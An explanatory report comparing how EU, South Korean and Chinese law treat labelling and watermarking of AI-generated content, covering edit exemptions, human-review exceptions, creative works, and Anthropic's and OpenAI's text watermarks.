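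California's AI Transparency Act, which applies to large AI companies, has no exception for small edits. Companies must offer a visible label for content their systems "created or altered", but the duty to embed a hidden mark refers to content "created by" the system. A company could argue that a retouched photograph needs no hidden mark because it is altered, not created. But the mark must include the name of the system that "created or altered" the content, which suggests that altered content needs one too.

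### Why the provider often cannot tell

Whether an edit changes the meaning of a photograph can depend on facts the provider does not have. The company whose tool erased the man from the fire photograph received only a picture and an instruction, so it does not know who he was or what the article will claim. It could ask, but a user who wants to hide an edit has good reason to lie.

A company can avoid the problem by selling a tool that makes only exempt edits, such as removing dust spots. A company with a general-purpose tool has to either sort its outputs or mark them all. Sorting them by the size of the change would miss the erased factory owner, and it would let users make a large change through a series of small ones.

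Edits to text are also hard to measure because a proofreading system usually returns the whole document. A person who submits a 3,000-word essay for spelling correction gets 3,000 words back, nearly all of them their own, so the length of the output is no guide to how much of it the AI wrote.

According to Orrick, signatories to the Code of Practice need not watermark text of fewer than 200 tokens, the units in which language models process text. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that the drafters had discussed this threshold, about 150 words, with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Signatories must watermark longer plain text even where detection is less reliable, subject to the Act's own exceptions.

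A provider's ability to leave light edits unmarked also depends on where it adds the mark. The European Commission lets providers add marks inside the model, while the model is producing its output, or afterwards in the product built around it. A product with a separate proofreading button could in principle leave the mark off when someone uses it. But if the mark is part of how the model chooses words, it will be in the output whatever the task. Companies that build products on somebody else's model may rely on that model's marks, so one developer's choice can determine whether many other products mark light edits.

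### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the most prominent example of this problem. It had signed the Code of Practice in July and announced that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generate.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of plausible candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" would do, and normally a random number decides between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they match the ones the key would have produced. A single word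 is almost no evidence of a watermark, and confidence grows with the length of the passage.

Because the watermark depends on free choices, its strength varies with the task. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it has to reproduce nearly all of the user's words, so there is little for the watermark to attach to. In a translation, Claude chooses every word. Set beside the Commission's examples, the results are uneven:

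| What Claude does | Does EU law require a mark? | What Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects grammar and punctuation | No | A faint watermark, perhaps too weak to detect |
| Translates a person's text | No | A watermark |
| Summarises a person's text | Yes | A watermark |
| Edits heavily | Yes, if meaning, style or intent changes | A watermark that looks the same as if Claude had written the text |
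| Converts a file's format | No | Signed metadata, for supported file types |

By early December, Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several from before August. Watermarking applies worldwide and covers Claude models that customers use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

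#### Does it cover too much?

Critics objected that Anthropic was marking work the law exempts. Before the detailed explanation appeared, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that human-written text might trigger detection even if Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated it. The technology site Ars Technica called the approach "nuke it from orbit", according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). Ars Technica asked Anthropic how the marks fit with the standard-editing exception, but the company's statement did not address this.

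The Next Web's headline contrasts two parts of Article 50. A publisher may release a wholly AI-written article without a visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility, while Claude's watermark can attach to an email that a person wrote. The contrast is less damaging than it sounds, because the label is a notice for readers and the watermark is an invisible signal that the AI-written article would carry too. If Claude only proofread the email, Anthropic's later explanation suggests that there would usually be no watermark to detect.

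In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), law professor Lilian Edwards describes how some small-business users and fiction writers worried that others would take a watermark as proof that AI had written their work. Guillaume Meyer, a developer, released a tool that he says removes the watermark. He explained that he objected to Anthropic's method and did not want to help fraudsters.

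A writer may not be able to check whether a text is watermarked. According to Anthropic's help page, watermark detection is still in a private preview for groups such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational organisations, and for selected businesses. A school might therefore be able to test a student's essay when the student cannot.

Other critics think the legal exception is too narrow. James Padolsey, quoted in Tsai (2026), argues that many legitimate uses need substantial rewriting, even though the ideas, judgement and responsibility remain with the person. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes a researcher who is not a native English speaker and uses Claude to put hard-won findings into fluent English. The resulting paper gets the same kind of watermark as a list of productivity tips written entirely by AI. Limiting the watermark to what the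 law requires might not help this researcher, because such rewriting may not be exempt.

#### Why Anthropic marks so broadly

Anthropic says it watermarks to comply with the AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". It has not published a specific reason for including exempt edits. The Next Web's explanation is that a watermark applied in the model works on the output alone and cannot distinguish a full draft from a corrected comma.

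Edwards argues that Article 50(2) does not require a mark for standard editing but does not forbid one either. If providers could mark only text that was entirely AI-generated, she says, the rule would lose most of its use, because its purpose is to alert people that text may be "artificially generated or manipulated", not to establish who wrote it. She also points out that file metadata could describe an edit more precisely, but it disappears when someone copies the text into an email or another document. In her view, the wrong inferences people draw from a watermark are more a problem of social norms than Anthropic's fault.

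Edwards is right about the wording of the Act, since an exception from a duty does not prohibit anyone from doing more. Penalties also encourage over-marking, because a provider risks a fine if it fails to mark text it should have marked, but does not breach Article 50 by marking a spelling correction. Over-marking mainly burdens users.

That drawback is small for proofreading and largest for translation. A novelist who has Claude translate a finished novel gets a text with a full-strength watermark, although every scene and idea is the novelist's own and the Commission exempts translation by name. Anthropic could reply that exempting translations would make it easy to produce unmarked AI text by generating it in one language and translating it into another. This argument justifies marking translations in a general chatbot, where the company cannot know who wrote the original, but it is less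 persuasive for a publisher that supplies its own authors' manuscripts.

A fuller record of a file's history would remove some of the ambiguity. The Code of Practice encourages providers to add more detail about that history and, as Orrick notes, encourages deployers to add a second layer to their labels that distinguishes "generated" from "modified", but both are optional. The European Commission does not require providers to keep a complete history of edits, and plain text has nowhere to store one.

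#### OpenAI's narrower approach

OpenAI announced a more limited scheme on 5 October. It planned to watermark "eligible" text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only for users in the EU, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Businesses that build on its models through its API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

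Under the arrangement for business customers, the customer decides whether to watermark and knows more about the task. A translation company can leave the watermark off, and a company that generates articles can turn it on. But a business that wrongly thinks its product only edits may send out unmarked text. Under the AI Act, such a business can be a provider with its own duty to mark.

OpenAI's tests also show how quickly later editing weakens the signal. Rijo reports that, at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. A weak or missing signal may therefore mean that AI lightly corrected a person's text, or that a person reworked a text AI had written.

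Rijo also notes that OpenAI has not published the criteria that make text "eligible". ChatGPT users in the EU cannot tell from the announcement whether a proofread letter or a translation will carry the watermark.

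## When does human review remove the duty to label text?

Under the second subparagraph of Article 50(4), a deployer must disclose that AI wrote a text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Readers cannot see a watermark, so they normally learn that AI wrote a text only if the publisher tells them.

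This exception covers only text. A newspaper can publish an AI-written report on the factory fire without a label if an editor properly checks it, but it must label a deepfake photograph beside the report however carefully the editor checked the photograph. VAUNET's *Transparency of media content generated by AI* (2025), a position paper from the German association of commercial media companies, called for the exception to apply equally to private broadcasters. The Act's wording gives broadcasters the exception only for text, such as articles on their websites.

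### Which texts the rule covers

In its July guidelines, the European Commission interprets "published" to mean that an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people could read the text, at the same time or one after another. A subscription newsletter counts, because it makes no difference whether readers pay. Private correspondence, posts on a company's internal network and messages to a small closed chat group do not count.

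A text informs the public if it aims to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest are those that concern society at large, even if only locally, and merit public debate or scrutiny. The Commission's list includes politics, courts, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic, scientific or cultural developments. The Commission expects the category to change over time.

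The Commission's examples show that the rule reaches well beyond news organisations:

| Needs a label unless reviewed | Outside the rule |
|---|---|
| A summary, on a newspaper's website, of a human-written article about a town council decision | A news summary that a chatbot gives only to the user who asked for it |
| AI-altered parts of a lifestyle article comparing how diets affect a disease | Advertising or product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability |
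| AI-altered reports with investor information on a listed company's website | A consultant's AI-altered advice to a client on complying with the law |
| A meteorological institute's storm warning on social media | Fantasy novels |

A newspaper that puts an AI summary above every article is publishing those summaries, even if people wrote the articles. If a reader asks the newspaper's chatbot for the same summary, the answer is not a publication.

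It is less clear whether the duty to label text covers written satire than whether it covers a fantasy novel. Suppose a satire account posts an AI-written news story about a finance minister's tax on laughter. The comedian could call it fiction, but it also expresses an opinion about a politician, and the Commission counts opinions as information. If the duty does apply, the comedian cannot use the lighter label, which is only for deepfakes, but could still avoid a label by reviewing the story and taking responsibility for it. Because the story is deliberately false, fact-checking it would presumably mean checking any real facts behind the joke.

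### What counts as review

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body has and uses real authority to approve, change or reject the text for substantive reasons, such as an unreliable source. Either human review or editorial control is enough for this half of the exception.

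A spelling or grammar check does not remove the duty to label text. Neither does automated review, quick approval without engaging with the content, or merely having an editorial policy. If a second AI system edits an AI-written article and a person then corrects the grammar, the publisher must still label the article.

The Commission sets no minimum amount of human writing. An editor who checks an AI-written article and finds nothing wrong can publish it unlabelled without changing a word. The Commission's definition also doesn't require a separate reviewer, so a freelance health reporter could both prompt the AI and review its text. But the reviewer must be competent in the subject. One of the Commission's examples of text that doesn't qualify for the exception is a self-published AI-written book on climate change that no competent person or organisation has reviewed.

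How deep the check must go is less clear. In Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026), which calls the threshold vague, the media scholar Krisztina Rozgonyi says regular professional editing should qualify. A political reporter has professional judgement, but a regulator might question whether they have the relevant knowledge to check an AI-written article on municipal bonds.

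#### Who is responsible

The other half of the exception requires someone to hold ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, including for the review. This can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company, but a person must examine the text. The Commission's reading is less strict than The Next Web's description of the rule as requiring a "named and accountable human editor".

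In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission says that the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy for the public to find, for example in a website's legal information. The Act's text has no such requirement. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), a project description for a study of newsrooms, also says that the law does not appear to require this. A publisher that hides these details may not breach the Act, but it gives a regulator reason to ask whether anyone is really responsible.

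The European Media Freedom Act, the EU's 2024 law protecting media independence, defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of a media service's content, whether or not anyone is liable under national law. The Commission wants the same term in the AI Act read in line with media law, but it also requires legal responsibility and applies the term to organisations outside the media. Its examples of deployers that can use the exception include a research centre that peer-reviews its blog internally, a civil protection agency whose official approves AI-written warnings, and a listed company whose compliance staff review its sustainability report.

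### An easier route for media companies

The Code of Practice (Bontcheva et al.) describes how its signatories can meet these conditions. Under Commitment 4, media companies can rely on their existing review procedures and professional standards if they are subject to editorial standards and to media regulation or self-regulation. A daily newspaper that answers to a press council would normally not need to write new procedures.

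All other signatories need a pre-publication review policy proportionate to their size and resources. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of the person or body with editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and procedures that ensure adequate review. Signatories must also publish contact details if these are not already public. They do not have to document the review of each text.

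The Code's first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), was more demanding. It would have required every signatory that used the exception, including newspapers, to keep the date of review and approval and a reference to the final version. The Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists objected in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026) that this could allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions. They proposed that regulators presume editorial control wherever a media outlet is legally responsible for what it publishes.

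The final Code no longer calls for records, but it did not adopt the presumption, so a newspaper that relies on its existing procedures must actually apply them to the text. Without records, a regulator investigating an article may have little evidence beyond the newsroom's claim that someone checked it, so a careful newspaper would still keep the article's editing history.

Rozgonyi expects that some smaller publishers will have to put their editorial policies in writing for the first time. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, observes that the exception shifts a publisher's risk rather than removing it, because a company that omits the label must be able to show a real review process. Labelling everything could be cheaper for a brand that publishes AI-assisted market commentary in bulk.

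Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act lets media companies declare to very large platforms, including social networks, that they do not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum*, a law firm's analysis, argues that a company making this declaration is in effect claiming the AI Act exception. But the exception depends on what happened to the particular text, and the declaration covers only the company's general practice.

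### A council article, from draft to headline

Suppose a local newspaper covers a council meeting about a library. The reporter gives an AI system the meeting papers and a recording, and it drafts 500 words saying that the council has voted to close the library. The draft needs no visible label yet, because nobody has published it. If the newspaper posted it without human review, it would need a label, for example near the headline. Running a spell-checker or asking a second AI system to verify the draft would not change that.

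The reporter instead compares the draft with the minutes and finds that the council voted only to consult residents about closing the library. The reporter corrects the draft, checks a quotation against the recording and removes a savings figure that has no source. This counts as human review because a person who knows the subject has examined the substance and checked the facts.

The news editor then reads the article, asks who opposed the plan and approves it. The editor could have rejected the article, so this is also editorial control, though either step alone would have been enough. The newspaper's publishing company holds legal responsibility and gives its contact details on the website. The article can therefore appear without a label even though AI wrote most of it.

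Two hours later, software that rewrites headlines to attract more clicks replaces "Council to consult on library closure" with "Council votes to close library", and nobody checks the change. According to the European Commission, text that AI modifies, supplements or reformulates after editorial sign-off counts as AI-generated or manipulated, and any substantive AI intervention at that stage means the exception no longer applies. The new headline is clearly a substantive change because it misreports what the council decided.

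The newspaper could now add a label, but it would do better to have an editor review the headline and restore the old one. If the AI headline is accurate, a new review should make the exception apply again, although the Commission does not say so.

If the newspaper chose a label, it is unclear how much the label would have to cover. The Commission says the exception becomes void, which suggests that the whole article needs a label. The Code allows signatories to label only the AI-generated or manipulated part where appropriate. The more sensible reading is that only the headline needs a label, because the editor's review of the rest is still valid.

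A rewrite that keeps the headline's original meaning is harder to classify. Changing the headline to "Council seeks views on library closure" fits the Commission's word "reformulate" but probably not "substantive". The newspaper can avoid the problem by generating headline options before sign-off, so that the editor approves them along with the article.

### Accountability and the right to know

Media companies argue that a publisher's accountability protects readers better than a notice that it used AI. ACT says commercial broadcasters are fully liable for their content whether or not they used AI, while AI companies and large platforms refuse responsibility. If the library story is wrong, a resident can demand a correction from the newspaper, whether a person or AI wrote it. VAUNET adds that labelling checked journalism the same way as content made to deceive could defeat the purpose of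 Article 50.

Critics reply that readers may want to know about AI use even when the facts are right. *AI-generated journalism*, published in Internet Policy Review before the Commission wrote its guidelines, argues that Article 50 may do too little to protect news readers from manipulation or help them protect themselves. In a European Commission press release about the Code (2026), Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that Europeans have a right to know whether AI made or altered what they read, especially if it can shape public debate. This case for labels is hard to reconcile with the exception, because a reviewed article about an election can shape public debate at least as much as an unreviewed one.

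The disagreement is about the label's purpose. If the label is meant to warn readers about unreliable text, a competent fact-check is a good substitute, and the Act's aims of reducing deception and misinformation support that view. But Bontcheva and colleagues write in the Code that disclosure is meant to tell people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. A fact-check cannot replace that disclosure, because an accurate article may still be entirely AI-written.

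The exception also makes a missing label hard to interpret. As the Media and Journalism Research Center notes, a person may have written the article, it may fall outside the rule, or the publisher may be relying on the exception. Readers cannot tell which, or whether a claimed review was thorough. The center's researchers will not try to judge from outside whether an outlet complies. They are starting with a few outlets in Hungary, Romania and Germany, recording what each one tells the public and then asking newsrooms what they do internally.

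A label is also ambiguous, because some publishers voluntarily label reviewed articles. The EU icon looks the same whether or not anyone reviewed the article, so a publisher that labels reviewed articles may look less careful than a competitor that doesn't. Publishers can reduce that risk by adding a few words beside the icon, such as "drafted with AI, checked by our news editor", though the Act does not require this.

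## How does South Korea treat artistic and creative works?

Article 31(3) of South Korea's AI Basic Act allows a lighter label for creative deepfakes, in wording close to the EU's. If a deepfake is an artistic or creative work, or part of one, the business that supplies it may give the required notice in a way that does not interfere with exhibition or enjoyment. The EU's clause eases a duty on the film studio or comedian who uses the AI system, whereas South Korea's Act treats them as users, whom it does not bind.

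Article 23 of the Enforcement Decree, a binding government regulation, sets out how businesses must give notice. The science ministry's non-binding transparency guidelines suggest methods for each type of service. According to Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, *Republic of Korea*, the ministry released the guidelines on 22 January 2026 and a revised version five days later.

### Must every deepfake carry a label?

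Descriptions of South Korea's labelling rule seem to conflict. The Asia Business Daily reported that deepfakes need a label people can recognise "without exception", while Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, a legal guide, calls the clause on art an "exception".

The Korean wording resolves most of this. The clause on art allows a business to "notify or label" in a less intrusive way, but still requires notice. The newspaper is therefore right that every deepfake a business supplies needs a notice, and Chambers is right that the usual method does not always apply. According to a law blog at NYCU, a university in Taiwan, the clause likewise changes only how notice is given.

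The ministry's guidelines contain the same softening. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) summarises what they require when a user downloads or shares AI output outside the service:

| | Ordinary AI output | Deepfake | Deepfake in an artistic or creative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Visible logo, or an invisible mark plus a notice at download | Visible logo or similar | A notice that does not disturb the work |
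| Video | Logo, notice at the start, or an invisible mark plus a notice at download | Logo or similar throughout | A notice at a different time from the main content, or one that is not visible |
| Sound | Spoken notice at the start, or an invisible mark plus a notice at download | Spoken notice at the start | A notice that does not disturb the work |

According to the English version of Shin & Kim's newsletter, the logo must stay on a deepfake video for the entire playback, while the Korean version requires it only for the entire AI-generated section. For a two-hour film with three minutes of deepfake footage, the difference is almost two hours.

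The option of an invisible notice is hard to reconcile with the requirement that users can clearly recognise the output as AI-generated, and the guidelines otherwise rule out machine-readable marks for deepfakes. The Decree partly resolves this by accepting a notice that users can easily check by sight, by hearing or with software, so an invisible mark might be enough for an artistic deepfake if users had a simple way to read it. Shin & Kim does not explain how the two rules fit together. A cautious business would add a short text or spoken notice at download, as the guidelines already require when ordinary output has only an invisible mark.

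The Decree also requires businesses to consider the age, physical abilities and social circumstances of their main users. An art app for children would presumably need a plainer notice than a tool for professional animators, even if both produce creative work.

### Film studios

Shin & Kim explains who has transparency duties using the example of AI that makes actors look younger, which comes from the ministry's separate guidelines on high-impact AI. The company that develops the technology and the company that sells it to film producers as a service both have these duties. The film company has none because it is only a user, and neither does a streaming platform that shows the finished film. Shin & Kim warns that the outcome depends on each company's actual role, so a studio that began selling its own de-aging system to other producers would probably become an AI business.

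The effects company must inform its users, and its user is the film company, which already knows that it ordered AI effects. Nobody has to tell the cinema audience. In practice, the clause on art mainly lets the effects company deliver footage without a logo on every de-aged scene.

In the EU, the film company itself would have to tell the audience about a deepfake. A Korean studio could therefore release a film without a notice at home but need one in Europe.

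Korean audiences have no general right to know how a work was made. In Bizhankook's *The Overflow of 'AI Creations', We Must Draw a Minimum Line*, a columnist points out that publishers have no legal duty to disclose that a book was written by AI, and argues that readers should at least know whether the author is human.

#### Who decides what is art?

A company that makes only film effects can safely assume its output will go into a creative work. But the supplier of a general video generator might get the same request from a film student and a fraudster, and has to choose the label before either uses the clip.

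Startup Alliance's *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (2026), an issue paper by the legal scholar Jeong Ju-yeon, lists the treatment of artistic and creative works among the industry's unanswered questions. Jeong asks where the line falls between a deepfake and such a work, and how far the clause on these works extends to film, advertising, games and graphics. She also asks whether playful services that do not aim to deceive should face the same rules as deepfakes.

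Unlike the EU rule, the Korean clause does not require a work to be "evidently" creative. A fake documentary that viewers could mistake for a real one would need the ordinary label in the EU, but a Korean business could argue that the lighter label is enough. This leaves more room for ambiguous art, but businesses get little guidance on which works qualify, and Jeong expects companies to respond to unclear exceptions by labelling too much.

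### Webtoons and animation

Webtoons are comics that people read by scrolling on a phone, and a visible label on each panel would be hard to ignore. Cho reports in *South Korea's New AI Law Raises Questions for Webtoon Creators, Platforms* that South Korea allows invisible, machine-readable marks for webtoons and animation, which has eased worries about disrupting reading.

This option probably depends little on the clause on art. Few readers would mistake a drawn character for a real person, so most webtoon panels are ordinary AI output under Article 31(2), where an invisible mark plus a notice is enough. The clause on art would matter for a webtoon with photorealistic scenes.

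Under the Act, a webtoon artist who uses AI only for backgrounds, colouring or editing has no labelling duty, whatever the style. Cho nevertheless reports that creators worry about how broadly the law defines "AI-generated" and whether even these limited uses could trigger a disclosure duty. The company that supplies the colouring tool, not the artist, needs to know whether a partly AI-made panel counts as AI-generated.

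Cho also writes that the law applies to platforms that distribute AI-generated works. That is probably too broad, since the film example excludes a streaming platform that only shows finished work. A webtoon platform that only publishes what artists send in should be excluded too, but one that also gives artists an AI drawing tool has to meet the duties for that tool. A platform can still require disclosure in its contracts with artists.

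### Games

Game companies had reason to expect stricter rules. In May 2025, Shin & Kim reported that the National Assembly Research Service, which advises legislators, considered a game that uses generative AI likely to be an "AI product" under the Act. That would have made its publisher an AI business, required to give advance notice and label output. *South Korea's AI-generated games face regulatory hurdles* described concern well beyond the games industry, including among film and television producers.

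The ministry's 2026 guidelines are narrower. They treat a game company as a user if it makes backgrounds or other assets with generative AI and puts them into a game, but as an AI business if players can interact directly with AI or if AI generates content while they play. Inven Global's *The AI Basic Act is in Effect*, a report on a 2026 seminar at the law firm Yoon & Yang, quotes the lawyer Jung Ho-seon as saying that the distinction depends on whether the company gave customers an AI feature. A studio therefore doesn't have to label a forest it generated before release, but it does have to label an innkeeper whose replies AI writes during play.

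Similar reasoning applies to pop music. Shin & Kim expects that an entertainment company would have to provide labels if it created a virtual artist that talks with fans through AI. A company that merely used AI to make a recorded music video would ordinarily count as a user.

#### What the industry still wants to know

On the day the Act took effect, *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law* (Kim) reported complaints from the games industry that it was unclear how the disclosure rules applied to interactive entertainment that counts as artistic expression. Regulators had said games could use labels that do not disrupt the experience, but had not set concrete standards.

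The guidelines answer part of this complaint. A game can identify an AI character in its name or in the first conversation, and can tell players when they log in that its voices are AI-generated. The guidelines leave unclear how far the clause on art extends, because it appears in the paragraph on deepfakes, while most dialogue from computer-controlled characters is ordinary output. Jung argued at the seminar that a similar exception could apply to games, because players already know that they are in an invented world and constant notices would break their immersion. The proposal is sensible, but Article 31(2) has no such exception. Jung suggested that the authorities could solve the problem without a new Act by actively interpreting the Decree's exceptions or issuing a ministerial notice. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*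 (2025) already allowed exceptions to be added by notice.

The seminar's audience raised a harder case, a game called *Mimesis* in which AI learns a player's voice and imitates it to fool other players. Telling players which voice is fake would ruin the game. Jung preferred a notice when players enter the game or start a session. A notice on the store page would not be enough, because the Act separates the duty to announce that a service uses AI from the duty to label what the AI produces.

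Screenshots are also disputed. If a player shares a picture of a conversation with an AI character, the company might have to treat it as AI output leaving the service, which needs its own label. Jung thinks the company does not have to, because the player is sharing a game screen and viewers can usually recognise it as one. This argument is persuasive for a screen full of menus and health bars but weaker for a photorealistic game with the menus hidden.

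Enforcement is unlikely to settle these questions before the ministry's grace period ends, in January 2027 at the earliest.

### Satire and the finance minister

Neither the clause on art nor Shin & Kim's account of the guidelines mentions satire, parody or fiction. A satirical video could still qualify as a creative work, since the Korean term covers creative expression in general. It would not have to pass the European Commission's test of being humorous.

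This question hardly matters for the comedian who posts the video of the finance minister announcing a tax on laughter. The comedian is a user and does not have to label the video under the Act, whether or not viewers get the joke. The same is true of a hobbyist, so the EU's distinction between the two does not apply.

The company that supplies the video generator does have a duty to label the clip. Because the clip is realistic, the version the comedian downloads should show a logo throughout. The company could rely on the clause on art only if it treated the clip as a creative work, and a general-purpose service has little basis for doing so. The AI Basic Act provides no penalty if the comedian then crops out the logo, as Shin & Kim notes. Someone who receives the cropped clip may therefore see no label even though nobody has broken the Act.

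The comedian would have to label the videos if they ran a website where visitors could make their own videos of the minister, because they would then be offering an AI service. They would have a stronger claim to the lighter label than the operator of a general-purpose generator, because the site would exist for satire.

#### Elections

A separate law applies to satirical videos that are part of an election campaign. Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act, in force since January 2024, forbids anyone to make, edit, share or post realistic AI-made sound, images or video for election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. Outside that period, campaigners may use deepfakes but must label them as virtual. The article has no exception for art or satire. Breaking the 90-day ban is punishable by up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won.

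This law would not normally cover a video joking about a minister who is not running for office. If the minister were running for mayor and a comedian posted the video a month before the vote to make him lose, it would be illegal even with a label. Whether a video counts as campaigning or political comment could therefore matter far more to a Korean satirist than anything in the AI Basic Act.

#### Advertising and the people who post

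The next change may come in advertising. In December 2025, the government announced plans to make advertisers label AI-made advertisements, after a series of promotions used invented experts and faked celebrities. Shin & Kim's newsletter describes a bill that would extend labelling duties by amending the Network Act, South Korea's main law on online services. The newsletter's English version applies these duties to "ad publishers", but the Korean version uses *게시자*, which means people who post content. In April 2026, Startup Alliance's paper still described changes to the Network Act as under discussion.

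If the bill covers only advertisers, it would not apply to the comedian's video unless the video promotes something. If it covers everyone who posts AI-generated content, the comedian would have to label the video for the first time. The AI Basic Act's clause on art would not automatically apply to that new duty, so legislators would have to decide whether the Network Act should also allow a lighter label for creative work.

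## Does China exempt creative content?

China does not exempt creative content. None of the 14 articles in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes an exception for art, satire or fiction. The mandatory national standard that took effect with the measures, GB 45438-2025, has no such exception either, and neither do the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" that both build on. However, anyone can ask an AI company for a copy without a visible label, whether for a painting or a sales brochure.

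### A test of confusion

China's first labelling rule, in force since January 2020, required a prominent label on "non-authentic" online audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality. According to Zilan Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Oxford China Policy Lab, 2026), the 2022 rules extended labelling to text, pictures and virtual scenes. They also distinguished hidden marks from visible labels, which a provider must add where the public could be confused or misled.

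The confusion test applies to types of service rather than to individual works. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a full translation of the standard, includes an appendix of typical services that may confuse the public. The list covers text-to-image, text-to-video and music generators, and any other service that can generate content or significantly alter it. A watercolour dragon from a general image generator would therefore probably need a visible label, even though nobody would mistake it for a photograph. The appendix is informative rather than binding, so a company whose tool makes only cartoons could argue that its service confuses nobody.

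The 2025 measures cover all AI-generated content. They kept the confusion test for the provider's visible label but did not apply it to the user's duty to declare AI content on platforms. An artist who posts an AI-generated picture of a dragon must therefore declare it, even if the provider did not have to label it visibly.

This duty covers only online publication, so the measures do not require an artist who hangs the dragon in a gallery to tell visitors that AI was used.

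### Small labels for everyone

The EU and South Korea let creative works carry a less intrusive notice, while China keeps the notice fairly small for all content. Under the standard, the label on a picture must sit at an edge or corner and mention both AI and generation or synthesis. The height of its lettering must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels on an ordinary vertical phone video 1,080 pixels wide. A video must show the label for at least two seconds from its opening frame, and labels in the middle and at the end are optional.

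The translated standard does not require the label to stay on screen or reappear throughout a video, contrary to what Xiong says in *The Label Mandate*. A two-hour film needs no more labelling than a ten-second clip, and a two-second label in a corner would do little harm to either.

Text and sound have still lighter options. A text can carry a small raised "AI", and a recording can open or close with a short-long, short-short rhythm, Morse code for the same two letters. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026), Yu Yonghe, who heads the regulator's Network Management Technology Bureau, explained that labels interfere more with reading and listening than with watching, and that some recordings are too short for a spoken notice. The lighter options help AI-assisted poets and musicians, although the regulator designed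 them for chatbots and voice services as much as for art. Listeners who don't know the rhythm probably won't realise it is a label.

### How to get a copy without a visible label

Article 9 of the measures lets a provider supply AI output with no visible label. The process has four steps:

1. The user asks the provider for an unlabelled copy. The user does not have to show that the work is artistic.
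2. The provider may refuse. If it agrees, it must use a user agreement to spell out the user's duty to label and responsibility for how the copy is used.
3. The provider supplies the copy and keeps logs, including information about who received it, for at least six months.
4. If the user publishes the copy online, the user must declare that it is AI-generated and label it with the platform's own tool.

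Article 9 mentions only the visible label, and OCPL confirms that the provider must still embed the hidden one in the file. In a March 2025 statement, reproduced on zgm.cn, the regulator said labels alert people and help trace where content came from. Removing the visible label from an illustration affects only the alert.

If everyone follows the rules, online viewers still learn that AI was used, because the platform shows a notice with the work. This is similar to the EU's lighter label for art, and in both cases the notice is lost when someone saves the file and sends it on. A user might also publish the copy without declaring the use of AI.

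OCPL gives the example of a digital artist who is willing to disclose the use of AI but does not want a large watermark across the picture. Whether such an artist can get a clean copy depends on the company. ByteDance, which owns the video platform Douyin, takes a different approach with each of three products. Its short-video production service Dramart offers a watermark-free option with an explanation of the legal requirements. Its image and video generator Dreamina, called Jimeng AI in Chinese, gives clean copies to paying subscribers and watermarked ones to everyone else. The overseas version of its video model Seedance 2.0 adds no watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. The measures do not cover price, so a student film-maker may have to pay a fee that a studio can easily afford.

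### What happens when a creator posts

Besides showing viewers one of the three notices that the measures prescribe, the platform writes a matching number into the file's metadata:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Number in the file | How a creative work might get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden mark | The content is AI-generated | 1 | An illustrator posts a clean copy exactly as the generator supplied it |
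| No hidden mark, but the creator declares AI use | It may be AI-generated | 2 | Editing software dropped the metadata, and the illustrator is honest |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that it is AI-generated | 3 | Someone uploads a screenshot of the picture, or a detector misjudges a hand-drawn one |

An honest declaration thus produces only a "may be", even though the illustrator knows the answer.

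It is less clear than the table suggests whether platforms must look for AI content. OCPL says they must actively detect it. Yu says detection is not mandatory, because many platforms lack the technical capacity. On Yu's account, the system relies on users' declarations and any traces platforms identify. This fits the wording better, since the duty to mark suspected content arises only once a platform has detected something. Still, the regulator's campaigns have pushed the large platforms to improve their detectors.

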